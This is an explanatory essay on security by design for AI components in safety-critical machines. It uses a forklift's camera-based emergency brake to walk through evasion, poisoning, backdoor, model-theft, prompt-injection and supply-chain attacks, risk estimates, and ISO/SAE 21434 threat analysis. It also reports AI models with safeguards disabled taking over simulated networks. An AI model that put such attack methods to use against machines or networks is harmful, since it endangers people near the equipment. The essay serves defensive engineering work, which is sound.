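# Security by design for AI components in safety-critical machines, and the shortage of AI security skills

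## Safety-critical machines, AI components and security by design

A safety-critical machine is one whose malfunction can kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage. Examples include cars, forklifts, industrial presses, robot arms and infusion pumps. Engineers used to write the control logic of such machines by hand, so a colleague could in principle read it and find out why the machine had braked or failed to brake. Part of that logic now often comes from a trained model, a mathematical function whose many internal numbers a computer has adjusted on examples until the outputs were mostly right. An AI component is a part of a machine whose behaviour comes from such a model. It can go wrong on its own or because an attacker makes it go wrong. Security by design means that the maker plans for such attackers from the first specification onward and stays responsible until the machine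 goes out of service.

Person detectors appear in several kinds of machine. WorkSafe Queensland, an Australian state regulator, describes one for wheel loaders, excavators and refuse trucks. A neural network (a common type of trained model) analyses images from several cameras, and an alarm sounds if anything in them looks like a person or part of a person. For robots, two German research institutes are prototyping the camera system presented in Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, which they intend as an improvement on the light barriers that usually protect people near a robot. In a factory, a small model inside a production line's controller can flag readings that do not fit the normal pattern. In medicine, a model in an insulin pump can predict the patient's blood sugar and set the next dose. Unlike the loader's alarm, which leaves the decision to the driver, the pump acts by itself, so a wrong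 prediction results in a wrong dose.

### Where AI sits in an industrial plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that control physical processes, such as those of a factory or power plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for the owners of critical infrastructure. It sorts uses of AI in OT by the Purdue model, a conventional way of dividing a plant into levels, with the physical process at the bottom and the company's business systems at the top.

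| Level | What is there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data on which models train |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or production line | Lightweight pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory control systems | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
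| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of process data | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of plant data, threat detection |

Predictive models, which turn sensor readings into a forecast or a classification, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies' table includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show what plants actually run. The agencies warn that language models can produce plausible but false answers, and so "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

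In most of the uses in the table, AI shows a person a recommendation and does not control the equipment itself. CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems in a system that acts directly on the process can escalate before operators notice. This advice is poorly suited to an emergency brake, which is meant to act when the human has not.

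Owners also do not always choose the AI they get. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and it may need an internet connection to work. CISA tells owners to press vendors for details in the contract, agree on the conditions for switching AI features off, and demand secure-by-design systems where possible. Buyers therefore depend on decisions the maker has already made.

### Malfunction and attack

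The engineering disciplines of functional safety and security both deal with machines that do the wrong thing. Functional safety aims to keep the risk from malfunctions of a machine's control systems acceptably low. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the basic standards in the field, defines it in Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013) as the part of overall safety that depends on units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". Security protects a system against deliberate attacks on its confidentiality (who can read its information), integrity (whether anyone has tampered with it) and availability (whether it works when people need it).

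Safety and security engineers reason differently about risk. Suppose each of two sensors misses a person once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are independent accidents, both sensors will miss the same person about once in 100 million encounters, which a safety engineer may reasonably call good enough. But an attacker who finds one trick that works on both sensors can make them fail together at a chosen moment, so that estimate no longer applies.

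People have confused protection against accidents with protection against attackers since the early days of shared computers. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) found that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment in which every apparent violation was an accident. Their controls could therefore contain little beyond accidents and errors. Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many widely used systems had plenty of features for preventing mistakes, but that these features did not justify any claim that the systems were secure.

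CISA and its partners use "safety" in two different senses. Their 2025 guidance for plants uses it only for physical safety. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which CISA wrote with several of the same partners, uses it to mean protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. A safety engineer and a security engineer can read both documents and disagree about what the word covers.

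"AI security" means protecting models, their data and the software around them from deliberate attack. In a draft profile of December 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes this from using AI to defend networks and from withstanding attackers who use AI. The security of AI-written code is also a separate subject, because a machine with no AI component may run such code, and an AI component such as a person detector may contain none. If a coding assistant writes an insecure update routine for a machine, the result is an ordinary software flaw, just as it would be if a programmer had written it.

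Institutions vary in how sharply they distinguish AI security from the security of other software. A European standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), classes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. Yet when ETSI (2026) announced that standard, it presented AI as a distinct challenge that traditional software had not posed. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA, Lai and Spring instead emphasize that AI is software and that its developers should begin by applying existing security practices. They grant that these practices leave some risks, such as inputs crafted to make a model misclassify what is in front of a car. But they point out that an attacker can also get a false output by breaking into the computer that runs the model, often by well-known means.

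That seems right as a matter of priorities, and it does not make the remainder small. NIST (2026) needs a whole taxonomy for attacks on machine learning, sorted by learning method, stage of the life cycle and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. (Its latest draft speaks of "SI systems", for super intelligence, where earlier writing has "AI systems".)

### Where security by design came from

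In 1972, the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Anderson and the panel behind the report concluded that a system designed without security from the start had little chance of becoming secure by retrofit. They reasoned that the operating system acts on behalf of every user, including the hostile one, so a designer must control what it may do while it serves a user, which local patches cannot achieve.

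Testing was no substitute either. Tiger teams, which tried to break into systems as an attacker would, had succeeded in every known attempt. The panel argued that even if a team had failed, the owner still would not have known whether the system was secure.

Saltzer and Schroeder explained that preventing all unauthorised use is hard because it is "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder had no method for doing this, so they offered eight design principles drawn from experience. The first is to keep protection mechanisms small and simple, because people must inspect them line by line to find improper access paths, which ordinary use never exercises. The second is to refuse access by default and list the cases in which to allow it.

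Microsoft made the idea part of its routine software development. In 2002 Bill Gates told the company to put trustworthy computing first. The most visible result, according to Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10*, was a development process meant to catch security problems early and avoid retrofitting. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it worked. Steven Lipner had sat on the Air Force panel 33 years earlier. A security adviser joined each product team at the requirements stage. During design, the team listed what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and how likely the harm was. Programmers then used scanning tools and code reviews, and a separate security team examined the product before release. The first concentrated security reviews nevertheless came late in development, because the products had already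 got that far when the company decided to hold them. Lipner and Howard call the timing a historical accident, though they came to think a late review was worth keeping as well.

In April 2023, government agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance on security by design for makers of software and other technology. CISA and its partners defined a secure-by-design product as one built in a way that reasonably protects against malicious actors gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. They also said that makers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, and that products should be secure as delivered, without extra charge, much as cars come with seatbelts. They accepted that this approach may raise development costs and that the products will still have vulnerabilities. A revised version followed in October with seventeen partner agencies, according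 to ZwillGen's *Secure by Design* (2023).

The word "access" in that definition is too narrow for AI components, because someone can put a misleading pattern in front of a camera without gaining access to anything. Lipner and Howard's older wording, under which software should protect itself and the information it processes and "resist attacks", covers this case better. So does a working definition of security by design as setting and meeting security requirements from the first specification through to retirement, with the maker responsible for them.

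### A forklift that brakes for people

In a Social Europe article about EU rules for AI in machinery, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a warehouse forklift whose emergency brake is controlled by a camera-based person detector. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the brake doesn't engage. The driver stops the truck by hand, just in time. Afterwards, nobody can establish whether the fault lay with the sensors, the training data or the model. The example concerns a malfunction, but an attack would look the same to the driver and, without records, to an investigator.

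The incident is imaginary, but comparable equipment is on sale. The camera in ELOKON's *ELOvision* processes its images on board and automatically slows the truck when it detects a pedestrian. Forkliftaction's *AI Motion* describes a camera with a range of 0.5 to 20 metres and three alert zones, which issues commands to slow down or stop. Transport Journal reports that a system from the manufacturer Hyster detects pedestrians up to five metres away and can optionally slow the truck gradually while the driver keeps control. These sources are makers' claims and trade news, so they show that such products exist but provide little evidence of how well they work.

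The truck in the example has six parts that matter for security.

| Part | What it does | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Delivers a stream of images, say 20 a second | Supplier |
| Training data | Warehouse images with the people in them marked | Data scientist |
| Model | Gives each possible person in an image a position and a score between 0 and 1 | Data scientist, starting from a supplier's pre-trained model |
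| Onboard computer | Runs the model and requests braking if a high enough score falls inside the danger zone | Embedded developer |
| Update channel | Brings new models and software to trucks already in use | Embedded developer and security engineer |
| Brake controller | Applies the brake on request | Safety engineer and embedded developer |

Some rough numbers show how little time the chain has. A truck that moves at speed $v$, reacts after a delay $t$ and brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

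$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Take 2.8 metres per second (about 10 km/h), a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, all of them assumptions for illustration. The truck then needs 2.8 metres. If the detector can first recognise a standing person at five metres, 2.2 metres are left over, which the truck covers in about 0.8 seconds. So an attacker does not have to disable the detector. It is enough to hold the score below the threshold for some 16 images in a row, and the brake will come too late.

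Five kinds of people build this machine. The data scientist collects the images, trains the model and measures how often it is right. The embedded developer makes it run fast enough on a small computer and connects it to the rest of the truck. The safety engineer works out what happens when a part fails and has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The security engineer does the same for attacks on a part. The supplier, usually another company, delivers the camera and the pre-trained model, and may know more about both than anyone at the forklift maker.

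Suppose the maker has sold 2,000 trucks when someone discovers that the update channel accepts any file from anyone. To fix this, each truck must check a digital signature, which proves that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it. The truck needs protected hardware to store the key for this check. Requiring that hardware takes one line in the specification. If the maker left it out, no software update can supply it, and technicians have to visit all 2,000 trucks. Likewise, records of where the training images came from are easy to keep during collection but may be impossible to reconstruct two years later. The maker can still make other repairs after the sale, such as retraining the model on new images or changing the threshold, if the trucks have an update channel it can trust.

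## How an attack on an AI component becomes a physical hazard

An attacker can make the forklift hit someone by causing a run of wrong outputs from its person detector, without tampering with the brakes. There are several ways to do this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of NIST's taxonomy, separates predictive AI, such as the forklift's detector, from generative AI, such as a language model, and lists the attacks that apply to each. Here are the main classes of attack, applied to the forklift.

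| Attack | What it does | What the attacker must control | What the forklift would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes what a finished model perceives so that it gives a wrong output | Something in the camera's view, such as a pattern on clothing | Drive on towards a person, or brake for nobody |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the training process so that the model learns wrong behaviour | Some of the warehouse images or their labels, before training | Miss people more often, everywhere or in one kind of situation |
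| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | Training images or a pre-trained model, and later the trigger in the camera's view | Brake correctly in every test, then ignore a person next to the trigger |
| Model theft | Copies the model or builds a close imitation | A way to feed in images and read the outputs, or access to the model file | Nothing yet |
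| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads and then follows | A document or message that reaches the language model | Nothing, because the detector reads no text |
| Supply-chain compromise | Tampers with a part before the maker receives it | A supplier's model, dataset or software library | Whatever the attacker built in, on every truck with that part |

Model theft injures nobody by itself, but it makes evasion easier to prepare. An attacker who can only watch the truck's reactions (a black-box attacker) has to test patterns on a real machine, where failed attempts may attract attention. An attacker who has the model's parameters (a white-box attacker) can work out a pattern on a computer, without access to the truck. An imitation of the model may be enough, because a pattern made against one model sometimes works on another.

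Prompt injection becomes relevant once a language model influences what the machine does. If a model assigns the trucks their routes after reading delivery notes, hidden text in a note might send a truck down a pedestrian aisle, although its emergency brake would still work. In *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), Xing, Li and colleagues point out that language models in robots often produce structured output that a control module executes, so manipulated text can lead to physical movement. Such text can also come from software tools. In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Hatami, Pham and colleagues describe agents that fetch data through external tools, which can return false readings or instructions if compromised.

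The timing of an attack determines who can prevent it. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes training-time attackers, who can alter what a model learns, from test-time attackers, who can act only against a trained model. The forklift maker can guard its own training data but cannot control what people wear or carry in a customer's warehouse, so the truck itself has to cope with test-time attacks.

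### The worst case and the average

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ the right answer (person or no person) and $f(x)$ the detector's answer. Evasion succeeds if the attacker finds a change $d$ for which

$$\lVert d \rVert \le e \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+d) \neq y.$$

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and $e$ is the largest size the attacker can use. In experiments on digital images, size often means the largest change to any single pixel, and researchers choose $e$ so small that people see no difference. For a pattern printed on a jacket, the area it covers is a more natural limit. In both cases the image still shows a person, so the right answer stays the same.

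Ordinary testing measures how often the detector is wrong on images as they come:

$$R_{\text{average}} = \Pr[\,f(x) \neq y\,].$$

Security depends on how often an attacker could make it wrong:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \Pr[\,f(x+d) \neq y \ \text{for some } d \text{ with } \lVert d \rVert \le e\,].$$

The worst-case rate can't be lower than the average rate, because the attacker is free to change nothing. It can be far higher.

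A toy model gives an idea of how much higher. Suppose the detector adds up $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either $+w$ or $-w$. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by $e$ mostly cancels out, so it typically shifts the total by about $\sqrt{n}\,we$. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every pixel by $e$ in the harmful direction, which shifts the total by $nwe$. For an image with a million pixel values, that is 1,000 times the effect of noise of the same size. So a detector that copes well with a dirty lens and bad lighting may still fail against a much smaller, calculated change.

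Real networks are not simple sums, but Xing and colleagues write that networks with many inputs often behave almost linearly, which is why small changes can add up in this way. Elsewhere in the survey, they attribute the weakness to the networks' non-linearity, so the explanation is evidently less certain than the effect itself.

The same difference shows up in the risk for the whole truck. Let $r$ be the probability that the truck fails to brake for a person in an ordinary encounter, $a$ the share of encounters in which somebody attacks it, and $s$ the probability that an attack makes it fail. Overall, the probability of failure is

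$$P = (1-a)\,r + a\,s.$$

As an illustration, suppose $r$ is one in a million, $a$ is one in ten thousand and $s$ is one half. Ordinary failures then contribute about 1 in a million to $P$ and attacks contribute 50 in a million, so $P$ is about fifty times $r$. If the data scientist makes the detector ten times better on ordinary images, $P$ falls by less than 2 per cent, while halving $s$ would cut $P$ almost in half.

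When somebody is attacking a truck, $a$ equals 1 and $P$ equals $s$. The ordinary failure rate is no longer in the formula, so a low rate is not evidence that an attacked machine is safe. A maker could truthfully report one missed person in a million encounters, but a customer whose warehouse contains a working attack could not use that figure to estimate the risk there.

The formula is not a forecast, because $a$ is not a stable frequency. Engineers can estimate $r$ by running trucks past people many times, but $a$ depends on an attacker's motives and opportunities. In a given warehouse, it may be zero for years and then jump when an attack pattern that works becomes available. $s$ is also hard to estimate, because it is the probability that the truck fails to brake, and many experiments measure only how often the model gives a wrong answer.

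### From the sensor to the brake

An AI component's wrong output has to get through the rest of the machine before it can hurt anyone. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced this path in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they drew a graph that leads from the attacker's action through errors inside the vehicle to a physical outcome such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to go further. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved any disagreements. The graphs are coarse and contain no probabilities, so they can show where an attack is likely to fail but not how often.

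A self-driving car has a longer chain than the forklift. Its sensors feed a perception stage that detects objects. A tracker follows each object from one image to the next, and a predictor estimates where it will go. A planner chooses what the car should do, and a controller turns the plan into commands for the actuators, the parts that steer, accelerate and brake.

A printed pattern, for example, can make a car's camera-based detector miss an object. The planner then receives no obstacle and plans a path through the object, the controller follows that path, and the car hits the object. Zhang and colleagues find that this happens only if the car relies on the camera alone, the detector misses the object in successive images, and the object is close. The forklift largely fits these conditions, since its emergency brake depends on a single camera.

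In better-equipped vehicles, combining data from several sensors (sensor fusion) removes many errors. The camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the data of a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Researchers had tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against combined sensors, so it is unknown whether the other 55 would work in a vehicle with several kinds of sensor.

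Sensor fusion does not guarantee protection either. Zhang and colleagues cite physical objects designed to escape both camera and lidar, and a lidar attack that dominates the combined result. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) describe a further weakness at night. When ordinary cameras capture little, a system may give more weight to its thermal camera, and an attacker who deceives that camera can then determine the combined result. A second sensor helps only if it works in the conditions the attacker has chosen and the system gives it enough weight.

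Errors can also die out over time. Vehicles commonly use trackers and Kalman filters, which combine each new measurement with an estimate from earlier ones, so a single bad image has little effect. To remove an object, an attacker must keep it hidden until the tracker drops it. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it works in fewer than 90 per cent of images. On the forklift, the attacker has to hide the object in about 16 images in a row. If each attempt had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, all 16 would succeed about 19 per cent of the time ($0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$). At 99 per cent per image, the figure would be 85 per cent. However, successive images look much alike, so successes tend to come in runs, and assuming independence probably underestimates the attacker's chances.

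A false obstacle triggers hard braking only if it appears close to the vehicle, where objects produce dense sensor data that is hard to fake. According to Zhang and colleagues, it remains difficult to fake an object within five metres of a modern lidar paired with a robust detector. Hiding a real object also tends to get harder at close range: one attack worked at five metres on certain lidar set-ups but became less effective as the object came nearer. This gives the forklift only limited protection. With the figures used earlier, the truck first recognises a person at five metres and needs 2.8 metres to stop, so an attacker who keeps the person hidden between those two distances has already prevented a timely stop.

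Whether other attacks cause harm depends on the surroundings. A car that misses a stop sign breaks a traffic rule, but a collision also requires cross traffic, and the car's map may contain the sign anyway. Details of the software can matter just as much. In one experiment, objects placed around a parked car caused a prediction model to predict that the car would move, and an approaching vehicle braked unnecessarily. Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo does not predict the motion of stationary objects, so this attack should fail against it. A researcher who connects a detector directly to a predictor without such rules will overestimate the danger.

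Later stages can also make an error worse. An attacker who cannot fake a car five metres ahead may be able to fake one farther off that seems to be approaching. The tracker accepts it, the predictor extends its path into the vehicle's own, and the planner brakes hard. Zhang and colleagues tested related effects on recorded driving data. When they switched a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car and its history, and the predictor produced no forecast for it. When they delayed the lidar data by one second, a widely used detector that combines camera and lidar missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. No real vehicle took part, so the results show that a path from attack to hazard exists, but not that an attacker could exploit it on a road. Still, earlier attacks had in some cases caused delays of more than eight seconds. The forklift has only 0.8 seconds to spare,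 so a correct output delayed longer than that is as bad as a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues left out end-to-end driving, in which one model turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Demontis and colleagues observe that such systems blur the boundaries between perception, planning and control. These systems may therefore lack some of the steps that now stop errors, such as a separate tracker or a fixed rule about parked cars. A maker can add such a step back with a safety monitor, a simpler and separately built function that overrides the model when its output would be unsafe. On the forklift, the driver has the last chance to stop the error.

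### How realistic such attacks are

A vulnerability is a danger only if someone has the access and the motive to use it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared what research papers assume about attackers with what 271 practitioners said about their own AI projects. All six attacks they examined were possible in at least some of the projects, but they concluded that research is often "too generous" to the attacker.

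The mismatch between the papers and the projects is clearest for white-box evasion, which requires outsiders to have both the model and a way to feed it inputs. Only 4.1 per cent of the participants reported such access, while 34.6 per cent reported that outsiders could feed the model inputs, with or without knowing the model. But most of the black-box attacks compared, which don't require that knowledge, needed between 100 and 1,000 queries (test inputs whose results the attacker can see), and only 4.8 per cent of the participants allowed a number in that range. More commonly, they allowed none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

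Access to training data was also rare, with outsiders able to reach it in 6.6 per cent of the projects. In 4.7 per cent they could also supply inputs later, which a backdoor attack requires. Papers on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, whereas participants tended to take either a large part of their data from public sources or none. But an attacker may not need the maker's data. Nearly half of the participants (48.1 per cent) fine-tuned a third party's model, meaning that they trained it further on their own examples. If someone plants a backdoor in a popular pre-trained model, makers who use that model can bring the backdoor into their own systems.

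These figures come from AI projects of all kinds, and fewer than one participant in ten worked in the automotive industry or for its suppliers. The participants also reported only the forms of access they knew about. For machines on sale, the survey probably understates how easy evasion is. For example, anyone who buys or rents a forklift can show its camera as many images as they like, even if the maker honestly believes that no outsider can query its model. With enough skill, they may even extract the model from the onboard computer.

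An insider at the warehouse who plans a single act of sabotage seems to have easier ways to injure a colleague, such as damaging the brakes, than attacking the model. Grosse and colleagues note that attackers weigh costs against benefits. Attacking the model is attractive when it offers something that physical sabotage does not. A poisoned model can reach all 2,000 trucks at once, and an accident it causes may pass for an ordinary malfunction. The likelihood of such an attack on a particular machine should be assessed in its risk rating.

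Grosse and Alahi (2024) also found gaps in the evidence on vehicles when they reviewed more than 170 papers for *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*. They introduced qualitative measures of how exposed a vehicle is to an attack and how severe the result would be. They also called for more realistic evaluations and more studies of whole systems, training-time attacks and attacks that transfer from one model to another. This fits the finding that only 4 of 59 attacks had been tested against combined sensors. *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, a policy brief from the University of California, Irvine, nevertheless treats physical attacks as the most critical and practical threat to self-driving vehicles, because they require no access to a vehicle's internal systems.

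Much of the most striking evidence comes from demonstrations, in which researchers cause failures to show that they are possible. Vassilev and colleagues describe altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane and made stop signs pass for speed limit signs. Aaryan and Zhou survey similar demonstrations against thermal cameras. In real-world tests, one group made detectors miss up to 100 per cent of pedestrians and created false obstacles with a success rate of 91 per cent. Another group used a board of light bulbs that cost about five dollars to lower a standard accuracy score for pedestrian detection in recorded infrared video by 34.5 per cent. These results are serious evidence of what an attacker could do, though the experimenters chose the equipment and the conditions.

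Attacks outside the laboratory have also occurred. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported cases of poisoning and evasion, but they note that few AI security incidents have come to light. They suggest that the small number of vulnerable projects may partly explain this. Poor detection could be another reason. They asked their own participants how easily they would notice an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to use. According to Hatami and colleagues, researchers disclosed a supply-chain attack in 2025 in which a malicious update to a tool server for AI agents secretly sent an attacker a copy of every email the server processed. The attack did not cause any machine to move.

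Most of what the car industry counts as cyberattacks are not attacks on AI. *Crossroads*, a report on 2025 by VicOne, which sells car security, estimates that ransomware cost the industry 300 million US dollars. It also describes a sharp rise in attacks on in-car entertainment systems and a cyber incident that disrupted Jaguar Land Rover. Such intrusions can be very expensive, and one that reached a braking system could be deadly. But they go through ordinary computers and software, and counting them as attacks on AI would make attacks on AI look far more common than this evidence supports.

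Conventional intrusions still matter for AI components, because AI can now carry them out cheaply. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled took over the institute's hardened simulation of a company network in every completed run. The median cost with the newer model was 168 dollars, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), although there were no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models more access than intended. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an Anthropic model had solved the institute's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts earlier that year. An intruder who reaches the forklift maker's training images can poison the next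 model, and one who reaches the update channel can replace the model on every truck. Cheaper intrusions don't make evasion easier, because evasion never required breaking into a computer.

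## Threat analysis for an AI component, worked through

The forklift maker now knows that someone could hide a pedestrian from its detector, but its engineers need security requirements they can build and test. They derive these from a threat analysis, a structured list of assets, attackers, attack paths, harms and risk ratings. The car industry's standard procedure is in ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which engineers usually call ISO/SAE 21434. It applies to road vehicles in series production, so a warehouse forklift is outside its scope, but little in the procedure is specific to roads. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO 24882* describes a draft standard for tractors and earth-moving machines in the same terms.

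### From asset to treatment

*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) applies a draft of the procedure to a car's headlamp. Engineers first identify an asset, something of value that an attack could compromise. Here it is the network that carries the command to switch the lamp on or off. They then describe a damage scenario, an adverse consequence for a road user, such as the headlamp going out during a night drive. The threat scenario is the potential cause of that damage. In this case, someone forges the lamp command, so the network's messages lose their integrity. The attack path is the sequence of actions the attacker takes to carry out the threat. The attacker breaks into the navigation computer over the mobile network and makes it send a false command, which a gateway forwards to the lamp.

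Engineers then separately rate how severe the damage would be (impact) and how easy the attack path is (feasibility). Impact has four levels, from negligible to severe, with separate ratings for safety, finance, operation and privacy. Dantas and colleagues rate the dark headlamp as major for safety because it might cause an accident. Feasibility also has four levels, from very low to high, and they rate this attack path as high. A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, which is 4 in this case.

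Finally, the maker chooses how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by removing the source, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it with a supplier or insurer, or retain it. Dantas and colleagues' software recommended a firewall between the gateway and the headlamp. If the maker reduces the risk, it writes a cybersecurity goal, a top-level requirement from which engineers derive detailed ones. If it retains the risk, it records its reasons so that someone can reopen the decision if the assumptions change.

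### Scoring the attacker's effort

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility but does not prescribe any of them. The most detailed method adds up points for the effort an attack takes. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the example values.

| Factor | What engineers estimate | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time to find a weakness, prepare the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
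| Expertise | Skill the attacker needs | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | How closely the maker guards the information the attacker needs | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Access | How easily, and for how long, the attacker can reach the target (the "window of opportunity") | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
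| Equipment | Tools the attacker needs | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

A sum of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For severe impact, the example matrix assigns these four ratings risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2. For major impact, each value is one lower.

For the headlamp attack, Dantas and colleagues assume two weeks for the hardest step, an expert attacker, restricted information, unlimited access and standard equipment. On the scale above, that makes 4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 13, the highest sum that still counts as high feasibility. One more point would make the feasibility medium and the risk value 3. They warn that their inputs are samples and may not reflect reality.

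The other two example methods are quicker but much cruder. Breier and Hou show that both give a very low rating to every attack path that requires physical access, regardless of the machine's defences. A maker using either one might well give a patterned jacket the lowest rating because somebody has to carry it into the warehouse, even though an employee could easily do so.

### Three threats to the forklift

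The three threats below share a damage scenario with severe impact, in which the truck fails to brake for a pedestrian and hits them. The points are illustrative assumptions. They follow the order of the table above and apply to the truck before the maker has added any countermeasure.

| Threat | Asset | Attack path | Effort and feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated scene | Integrity of the camera's view | Rent the same truck, develop a printed pattern that hides a person, bring it into the warehouse | 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, high | 5 |
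| Poisoned training data | Integrity of the training images and labels | Get work with a labelling contractor, mark people beside a certain sign as background, later put up that sign | 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 17, medium | 4 |
| Tampered model update | Integrity of the model on the truck | Break into the update server, replace the model, wait for the trucks to install it | 4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 14, medium | 4 |

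The poisoning path plants a backdoor, so the attacker needs access to the labels before training and to the warehouse afterwards. Analysts easily forget such conditions. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment framework for attacks on machine learning, lists them for each attack variant, such as whether the attacker must change labels or present the trigger physically.

Each threat should lead to a requirement that a tester can check. For the manipulated scene, the requirement could be that the truck, driving at 10 km/h, stops short of a standing dummy in 300 out of 300 runs. The dummy would carry patterns that a separate team has developed against this version of the model. A truck that fails in 1 per cent of such runs would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). A pass is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate against that team's patterns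 is below 1 per cent, but a better team might find patterns that cause more failures. The maker also has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model.

To guard against poisoned data, the maker could have two contractors label every image independently and start training only after someone has resolved each disagreement. The maker can test this by secretly planting 100 wrong labels in one contractor's delivery and checking that all 100 show up as disagreements. Using two contractors roughly doubles the cost of labelling, and it does not stop an attacker who manipulates the images but keeps the labels correct.

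The requirement for the update is the simplest. The truck installs a model only if the file has a valid signature from the maker and a newer version number than the installed model, and otherwise keeps the old one. In testing, the truck must refuse a file with one altered bit, a file signed with the wrong key, and a genuine but outdated file. Conventional security has long had exact solutions to this kind of problem, but the requirement for the scene, where the attack exploits the model itself, can only be statistical.

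With signatures in place, the attacker would need the maker's signing key. If that changes the points for knowledge from 3 to 11 and for access from 1 to 10, the total rises from 14 to 31, feasibility falls to very low, and the risk value falls to 2. Breier and Hou would not accept that reduction based only on a design document. They study hardware attacks, in which a well-timed electrical disturbance can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that checks a signature. Under their rules, engineers cannot count a chip's resistance to such attacks until they have evidence of it. That evidence must be test results if a successful attack would extend beyond one vehicle and could cause major or severe harm.

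Their concern with the number of vehicles points to a weakness in the forklift table, where neither the impact levels nor the effort points account for how many machines one attack can reach. A printed pattern has a higher risk value than a tampered update, although the pattern works only where someone carries it and the update could reach all 2,000 trucks. A maker that worked through the list in order of risk value would deal with the warehouse saboteur before the attacker who can compromise the whole fleet.

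### Where the method strains

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel, 2025) points out that developers change an AI model only indirectly, through the things they derive it from, so these are assets too. It distinguishes eight kinds of AI asset: inputs, outputs, details that explain an output, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of doing so, and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of the network or the speed of learning). Some, such as validation results, are easy to overlook. A report noting that the detector often misses people in dark coats beside the racks would help an attacker, so the maker should protect it.

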